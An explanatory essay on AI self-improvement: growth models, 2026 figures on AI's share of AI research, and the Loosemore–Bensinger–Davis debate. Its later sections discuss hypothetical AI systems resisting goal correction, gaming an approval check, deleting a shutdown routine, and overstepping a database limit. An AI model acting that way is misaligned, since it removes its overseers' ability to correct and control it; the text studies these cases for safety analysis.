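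One proposed kind of self-improving program contains a complete description of its own code. It uses the description to simulate itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version of itself, which then does the same. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. Jiang Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only a system with this structure can keep modifying itself recursively without human help, and they call this requirement the introspection threshold.

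They prove that such a program can eventually turn into any other program, but the proof doesn't require it to recognize a good design. One of their constructions replaces part of its own code with every possible string in turn, starting with the shortest, and accepts every result. It would eventually reach a brilliant design and then replace it with the next string. This program has the structure they require but no tendency to improve. They acknowledge that the structure doesn't guarantee better performance, so crossing their threshold is not evidence that a system is intelligent or about to become so.

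They also prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself in any way must have a description of itself. This is close to saying that a program can't make a planned change to something it can't read. The proof doesn't establish the conjecture, because a system may be able to keep improving without being able to rewrite everything. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without access to its base model's weights, which shows that partial access can be enough for large gains. It isn't a counterexample to a claim about systems that need no human help, because it relied on tests that people had written.

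Jiang Zhang and colleagues review other researchers' experiments and conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves. The evidence is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage. No one has shown that a deployed model can read and change its own weights, which are far too numerous to fit into the text it can consider at one time.

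The review also gives evidence for other explanations of why self-improvement slows down. It cites Huang and colleagues, who found that language models are poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often make it worse. A model trained on the output of earlier models can also gradually lose the variety of the original data. Jiang Zhang and colleagues accept that this loss would happen even to a system with a perfect self-model.

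An experiment could help separate these explanations. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent reads its own code and the records of its failures before it proposes a change. Researchers could keep the tests the same and vary how much of this the agents see. If agents that saw less stopped improving earlier, a better self-model would be worth pursuing. Researchers could also keep the agents' access the same and vary the tests. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, one of the systems in the review, already lets its evaluators evolve alongside its agents. If agents with the same access kept improving under better evaluators, the verifier would be the more likely limit.

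## When self-improvement speeds itself up

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores rose a long way, but that doesn't show that progress was speeding up, because scores can keep rising even if each round adds less than the one before. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to lead to enough others. Yudkowsky asked how many further improvements each one would lead to in a seed AI.

### Counting the dominoes

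Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements of the same size. Those lead to *k*² more, then *k*³, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total including the first improvement is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

With *k* at 0.5 the total is 2, as in the comparison with Turing's pile, and with *k* at 0.9 it is 10. At 1, each improvement leads to another, so the total grows without limit. At 1.1 it grows even faster, passing 18 after ten rounds and 1,280 after fifty.

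The main weakness of this arithmetic is that it keeps *k* and the size of each improvement constant. Programmers usually find the large, easy improvements first, so both should tend to fall. But a new idea, such as a better way to search, may suddenly make many more improvements possible.

The sum also leaves out time. If *k* is 1.2, the number of improvements per round grows about sixfold in ten rounds, but those rounds could take ten hours or ten years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this by modelling a whole system of AI research instead of a single program. Its model separates how much better AI helps researchers, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to reach the people and programs doing the research. For example, a better coding agent that takes six months to train and test can't speed up research until it's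 ready.

### Three kinds of growth

A common way to include time is the equation

*dI*/*dt* = *cIʳ*.

Here *I* is the program's ability, and *dI*/*dt* is how fast that ability grows. The constant *c* sets the pace, and *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. The table shows what happens if ability starts at 1 and *c* is 1 per year.

| *r* | Ability after *t* years | Time taken by the first three doublings |
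|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 10, 14 and 20 months |
| 1 | *eᵗ* | 8.3 months each |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 6, 3 and 1.5 months |

When *r* is below 1, ability keeps growing but takes longer and longer to double. The dominoes, by contrast, stop at a fixed total when *k* is below 1. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability becomes infinite after a finite time, which is one year if *r* is 2. No real program can become infinitely capable, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

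It would be hard to tell early on which kind of growth was happening. With *r* at 1.1 rather than 1, the first doubling takes 8.0 months instead of 8.3, and no existing test of AI could reliably detect that difference. After five years ability would be 1,024 instead of 148, and after ten it would be infinite.

In the equation, *c* includes everything except the program's ability. If a company buys twice as many chips every year, *c* rises and progress can accelerate even if *r* is well below 1. Accelerating progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development.

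The value of *r* also depends on how people measure ability, so a claim about *r* means little unless it specifies the scale. Suppose one researcher records the length of the longest task a program can finish, and another records how many times that length has doubled. If the length doubles every four months, the first measurement grows exponentially, with *r* equal to 1, while the second grows linearly, with *r* equal to 0.

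### Do the returns rise or fall?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued that a mind can reinvest computing power, faster computers or better algorithms in building a better mind. He looked to human evolution, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs for evidence of how much improvement this reinvestment yields.

Human evolution was central to his case for high returns. The brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size over a few million years, and their abilities seem to have grown much more. Natural selection did not become more intelligent during that time, so he argued that progress should have slowed sharply if each step had been far harder than the last. He saw no sign that it did. A self-improving AI would have a further advantage, because its designer, the AI itself, would also improve.

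The fossil record is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that larger brains were worth the extra food they needed, not how hard the next improvement was to find. Chimpanzees also had millions of years, but their brains did not grow in the same way.

The case for diminishing returns comes from measurements of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In all of them, ideas became harder to find, so steady progress required more and more research. With a fixed number of researchers, *r* in these industries was well below 1.

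Yudkowsky objected that in this kind of evidence the researchers' brains had stayed the same. Suppose a team takes two years to double the speed of computers. If the researchers ran on those computers, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling took 50 per cent more work than the last, the series would still finish in eight years. But if each took three times as much work as the last, the doublings would take two years, then three, then four and a half. The dispute is about whether ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

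Yudkowsky, who did not claim to have settled the question, proposed that each side write down its curve for the return on investment and state which assumptions it thought history had ruled out.

A company can run many copies of an AI researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. If a new method lets each AI researcher run on a third of the chips, a company with 1,000 AI researchers can run 3,000 without buying more chips. Whether the 3,000 make progress three times as fast depends on what else their research requires.

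### What can hold the loop back

AIs that do research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If three times as many AIs share the same chips, each has at most a third as many for experiments. Some experiments also have to happen in order. An AI that needs the result of a month-long training run before choosing the next one can do twelve a year, however fast it thinks.

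A related limit is that some better algorithms work only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given ability. They cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version, ability equals the computing power used in training multiplied by either that power or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With a computing power of 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. Researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they expected to have more chips each year, so this limit might weaken if they looked for improvements that don't need more computing power.

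The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, but getting more requires factories, electricity and money. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States. Better AI can earn money to buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop, but this loop depends on customers, suppliers and construction, so it is slower than changing a program.

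Speeding up one part of the work also leaves the rest as it was. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) calls this by its usual name, Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes 80 per cent of the time on a project, and AI makes it eight times faster. The project becomes only 3.3 times faster, and even if AI wrote the code instantly, it would be five times faster at most. Anthropic had already found that people could not review code as fast as Claude, its AI model, produced it.

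The quality of the tests matters too, since the loop improves whatever they measure. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for algorithmic progress to speed itself up. Programs may advance quickly when improvements to them are easy to check, while progress is slower on new model designs that take a large training run to test. This gives some support to the view that a seed can start improving without common sense. But it also suggests that such a seed might become extremely good at optimizing programs while gaining little ability to deal with people, suppliers or laboratories.

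Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that the result does not carry over to real training.

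METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, gave six AI models code that people had already improved many times. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 per cent each. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that a person needed about 16 hours for each further 1 per cent, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed. The AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from a recent record and made only small contributions. Work that produces large gains at first can become slow and expensive once the easy improvements are gone.

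### How much AI contributed to AI research in 2026

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out in a note for METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or complete autonomy. Anthropic uses it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says that Claude can't do this yet.

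Most figures on AI's part in AI research come from the companies that develop it. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their value.

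In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In an outside review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of estimating such gains.

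AI could account for more code and busier engineers, but better models also come from more chips, more data and human ideas. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June report did not separate these causes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because it presented faster coding under human direction as a system improving itself.

In September, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated closely on more than 90 per cent, but none of the work reached AL5.

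Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described this share as driven by Claude. "Driven" is easy to misread, because under the definition a person still gives the instruction and supervises the result. Anthropic calculated the figure itself, using its own models to rate internal records such as Slack messages.

Other companies' figures often measure the resources used in research rather than its results. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. This shows that researchers found the agents useful or wanted to try them, but it doesn't measure how much faster the researchers made discoveries.

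Evidence about judgement is more mixed than evidence about code. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model can often help someone who has gone wrong, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall.

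Claude agents also studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people had recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

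Anthropic concludes that Claude can at least match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues add up the loop's effects to find out whether it can keep speeding itself up. Better algorithms may make further ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find more algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

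For example, suppose a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 per cent. It also raises AI's ability by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in ability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent. The gain in ability therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.7. This total corresponds to *r*, and since it is below 1, progress will slow unless people add more researchers or chips. If AI's ability became twice as useful to research, so that the 0.5 rose to 1, the total would be 1.1 and progress would keep accelerating with the same researchers and chips.

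To estimate the real strength, Cunningham and colleagues measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They concluded that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI had since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported, each point would have raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

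The true average may be below 9 per cent, because the fourfold gain is probably too high and research depends on more than researchers' work. But an average can also hide a recent rise. If productivity had grown by half over the first eight points and reached four times its original level by the end of the next eight, each of the later points would have raised it by 13 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calculation "very loose" and did not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

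In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and then made its own estimate. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

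If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with the system card. At the upper end of the range, AI would have more than doubled the speed of progress. METR had access to training information, unpublished results and staff, so this is better evidence than a poll. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

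Even an accurate figure of 1.7 would not show that *r* is above 1. A new tool can make research 1.7 times as fast without speeding it up any further. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the faster research would have to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, without extra people or chips.

### Where people still come in

These systems do not fit neatly into the epochs Yudkowsky described in 2002. They understand code far better than the AI he expected would struggle to replace an unsorted list with a sorted one. By Anthropic's figures, AI is also past the stage of improving only a handful of parts. Claude does a large share of the programming, and in projects such as the one on weak supervisors it makes some of the same kinds of improvements as the researchers. But Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrites itself, whereas Claude contributes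 to a later model that people plan, pay for and decide to train.

People still choose most of the goals and decide which results to trust, which takes so much attention that the agents are often idle. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person's instruction, decision or approval. Without the waiting, the same sessions would take about a fifth as long. The share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes", all needing attention.

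People also supply the chips, electricity and buildings. An AI may suggest a better chip, but engineers have to test it, a factory has to make it, and someone has to pay for both before the AI can use it.

Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Most of the work may be like that, but by Amdahl's law, the part left to people limits how fast research can go. If choosing problems and judging results takes 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes twenty times as fast. A better model could then speed it up only by taking over some of the remaining 5 per cent or helping people do it faster.

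## Whether a system without common sense could be dangerous

As long as people check an AI's results, they can catch it when it misunderstands them. A seed AI is supposed to outgrow this supervision, so some writers fear that it could become enormously capable while still pursuing a crude version of what its makers asked for. Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that this combination makes no sense, because a machine able to misread people so badly could not also be superintelligent.

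### The nanny and the drip

His title comes from a scenario that Gary Marcus described in the New Yorker. Someone programs an all-powerful computer to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar scenario from Yudkowsky, programmers train a network to recognize smiling faces and use the network to define happiness. Once the AI is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The researcher Bill Hibbard objected that this AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one.

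Loosemore turned this objection into an argument about logic. A superintelligent nanny would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it often has to cut a search short. If its programmers say that the drip plan results from a design error, that is strong evidence that its reasoning has failed. To go ahead with the plan anyway, it would have to assume that its conclusions could not be wrong, an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thought a mind that knew it made mistakes could not coherently assume this.

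So far this is about what a superintelligence would do, not how it came to exist. A longer version of the paper, on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds the connection to self-improvement. If the machine ignores the evidence about the drip, Loosemore asks, why would it have done so only once? More likely it "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", and then it could hardly have become superintelligent. Put together, the argument is:

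1. A superintelligent AI knows that its reasoning is fallible.
2. An AI that forces the drip on people ignores overwhelming evidence that it has made a mistake.
3. An AI that ignores such evidence about people's wishes also ignores it about other things.
4. An AI that regularly ignores such evidence can't improve itself into a superintelligence.
5. Therefore no superintelligence will force the drip on people.

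The argument links common sense to self-improvement through its third premise, that bad judgement about people's wishes comes with bad judgement in general. If that premise is false, an AI could be very bad at judging what people want and still be excellent at redesigning programs.

There is a reason to doubt this. Suppose a seed has a false belief about how its memory works, and its next version crashes as a result. It must correct the belief or stop improving. But suppose its makers ask it to reduce the number of customer complaints, and it removes the complaint form. The count falls to zero, every test passes and the program runs faster. Nothing in the seed's work on its own code exposes this mistake, so it could repeat it for many generations. Loosemore could reply that the customers will protest and that an intelligent seed would notice.

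### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), had answered an earlier version of the argument in 2013. In MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, he argued that a system can understand a wish without being moved by it, just as a person can come to understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. The seed might know exactly why the customers are angry, and even predict what they will write. But its makers gave it the goal of a low count, and it has met that goal because the count is zero.

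*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a comment on the argument, denies that the nanny ignores evidence. It explains that the AI Yudkowsky had in mind would listen to the protests, update its beliefs and understand that its programmers now consider its goal a mistake. The AI would still pursue the goal because they never programmed it to want what they want. It could understand their wishes correctly and still act against them, as a con artist does with his victim, so it need not think itself infallible.

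Loosemore restated his case on LessWrong in 2015, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, and a reader put the objection to him more precisely. The reader asked why a machine built to maximize B001, the programmers' definition of benevolence, would change itself to maximize B002, the definition they would have preferred. Loosemore answered that he was using "benevolence" in its normal human sense, and that the gap between this sense and the code was the subject of his paper. He thought the reader was only repeating a view the paper had already refuted. This doesn't answer the question, because the gap shows that the programmers made a mistake but doesn't give the machine a reason to correct it.

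Loosemore had a better reply, which he called checking code. It would compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI designed to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why the AI would not have to check that plan with them first. A check that worked as intended would stop the plan. But the AI would then be safe because its programmers had given it a reason to follow their answers, which is what Bensinger said they needed to do. They could also get the checking code wrong. For example, if the code counts a plan as approved when nobody objects within an hour, the AI could get a plan approved by submitting it while everyone is asleep.

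Loosemore also thought that the scenarios were based on the wrong kind of machine, one that reasons with explicit statements and calculates a score for each possible outcome. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a system, the drip plan would conflict with thousands of things the AI knows about people, and no single goal could override them all. He noted that no machine of the logical kind had reached human-level intelligence, while about seven billion people had done so using, in his view, the other design. But people often understand one another's wishes and disregard them, so their example doesn't show that the design is safe.

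He even expected a badly designed logical AI to notice its contradiction and rebuild itself as a swarm system. It might do so if this improved its reasoning, but unless the redesign also changed its goal, better reasoning would only help the machine maximize B001.

### When the goals go in

A finished superintelligence could tell its makers what they should have asked for, but only after they had built the seed. Bensinger also argued that the seed's first goals come from programmers who don't fully understand human values. The seed doesn't understand those values either, and later versions inherit its goals.

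In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that programmers can't simply wait until an AI understands their intentions and then correct its goals, because the AI will generally resist the change. For example, if the complaint program were given a different goal, it might restore the complaint form, and the number of complaints would rise. An AI that judges the change by its present goal therefore has a reason to prevent it.

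Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom had exaggerated how hard it would be to program ethics into an AI. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book, he noted that Bostrom illustrated the difficulty with the complexity of computer vision, even though vision is itself a central problem of AI that Bostrom assumed researchers would solve. Davis considered understanding ordinary human ethics one of the easier problems. An AI would need that understanding to follow stories and to manipulate people, since an AI that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulation. If the AI could understand human morality, he saw no technical difficulty in getting it to comply.

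He suggested choosing a group of admirable people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He specified that they should all be dead, so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences. He meant this only as a minimum standard, enough to rule out exterminating or enslaving humanity, and admitted that it was impossible until an AI had a very powerful understanding.

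Bensinger replied for MIRI that a seed can start improving before anyone has solved every problem in AI. A blind seed could work on vision later, and people could easily check whether its programs recognized objects. Progress in ethics is harder to check because people disagree about the answers, and a failure there need not make the system less powerful. He also saw a problem with asking an AI to do as Gandhi would have wanted. Programmers may get the definitions of "Gandhi" and "preference" wrong if they code them before the seed exists, but if they wait and ask the seed to work them out, they already need some assurance that it will answer honestly.

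Language models have changed the order of these steps. A base model learns a great deal about what people approve of before developers train it to follow instructions. A current model can guess reasonably well whether Gandhi would have objected to a plan. This weakens the argument that a seed must receive its goals before it understands much, and makes Davis's proposal easier to try.

It doesn't remove the difficulty he overlooked. To train a model to act on its guesses about Gandhi, developers have to choose which behaviour to reward. If their scoring method gives considerate conduct and a merely considerate tone the same score, the model may learn only the tone. Its knowledge of Gandhi would be intact, and would even help it sound convincing.

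### Good at code and ignorant of people

A seed that works only on programs might never learn much about people. It could become very good at code without knowing that someone might mind losing a file. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2016) argued that the danger from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these threaten individuals but not humanity.

A system without common sense could endanger individuals. For example, someone might connect an optimizer to a hospital's network with the goal of finishing its calculations sooner. It could shut down programs that use memory but rarely do anything, including one that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart stops. It might also delete its own shutdown routine because none of its tests uses it. It could do this without fearing being switched off or knowing that anyone might want to switch it off. Davis proposed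 an off switch that would survive this. It is a device inside the machine, but out of the program's reach, that cuts the power when it receives a signal.

Ignorance also limits what the optimizer can do. If Davis is right that manipulation requires a good understanding of morality, the optimizer couldn't talk a technician out of using the switch. It would not foresee that the hospital would disconnect it after investigating the missing alarm, and it would have trouble getting more chips from a supplier. Bundy's conclusion is therefore plausible for most such systems. But as ordinary computer worms show, spreading to other computers takes skill with code more than knowledge of their owners. The damage then depends on what those computers control. Davis wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, with protection against sabotage by AI.

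In 2002 Yudkowsky had a different worry, that people could not judge a system in human moral terms if it grew from a core that doesn't deliberate. The hospital optimizer is neither cruel nor negligent in the usual sense, since it has no concept of a patient. Eurisko's heuristic H59 wasn't lying either when it took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A person who causes harm can often explain what they were trying to do, and others can argue with the explanation. With the optimizer, the programmers can work only on the code and the test. If it later learned about people because that helped it finish its calculations, it would become more capable, but the programmers would have no reason to expect it to become kinder.

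### Misreading a limit or disregarding it

It can be hard to tell whether a system has misunderstood its limits or disregarded them. For example, a developer might ask a current language model to repair a billing program without touching the customer database, and the model might change a customer's record.

A general lack of common sense is an unlikely explanation, since much older models did nearly as well as people on some tests of it. But a model with broad knowledge of the world can still misread a particular instruction. This model may have mistaken the database for a test copy, or lost track of the instruction during a long task. It may also have represented the instruction correctly and changed the record anyway, because its training had rewarded finished repairs. The database alone would not show which of these happened, since it would look the same in each case.

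Testers could begin to separate these explanations by showing the model the instruction and the proposed change in a fresh session and asking whether it has permission. Suppose it correctly answers no 99 times out of 100, but makes the change in 20 out of 100 similar tasks. A general inability to understand the limit would then explain few of the violations. The model might still forget the limit while working, so the testers could repeat the instruction just before the critical step. If violations fell from 20 to 2, forgetting would be the likely cause of most of them. If they fell only to 18, the testers would have better evidence that training had led the model to put finishing the repair ahead of staying within the limit.

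Even that result wouldn't show that the model had a hidden goal or would resist correction.

A model that understood the limits of its task but regularly exceeded them, and was still a good programmer, would pose some difficulty for Loosemore's argument, because its disregard for people's wishes would not have come with bad judgement in general. A language model is also closer to his swarm design than to his logical one, because its knowledge is spread across its weights and no single line of code states its goal. He expected swarm systems to be inherently stable. He could answer that nobody built this model's motivations the way he proposed, and that exceeding the scope of a task is a much smaller error than putting humanity on a dopamine drip. People also direct the development of today's models, so an example like this can't settle whether a seed that made such errors could improve itself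 without people directing it.
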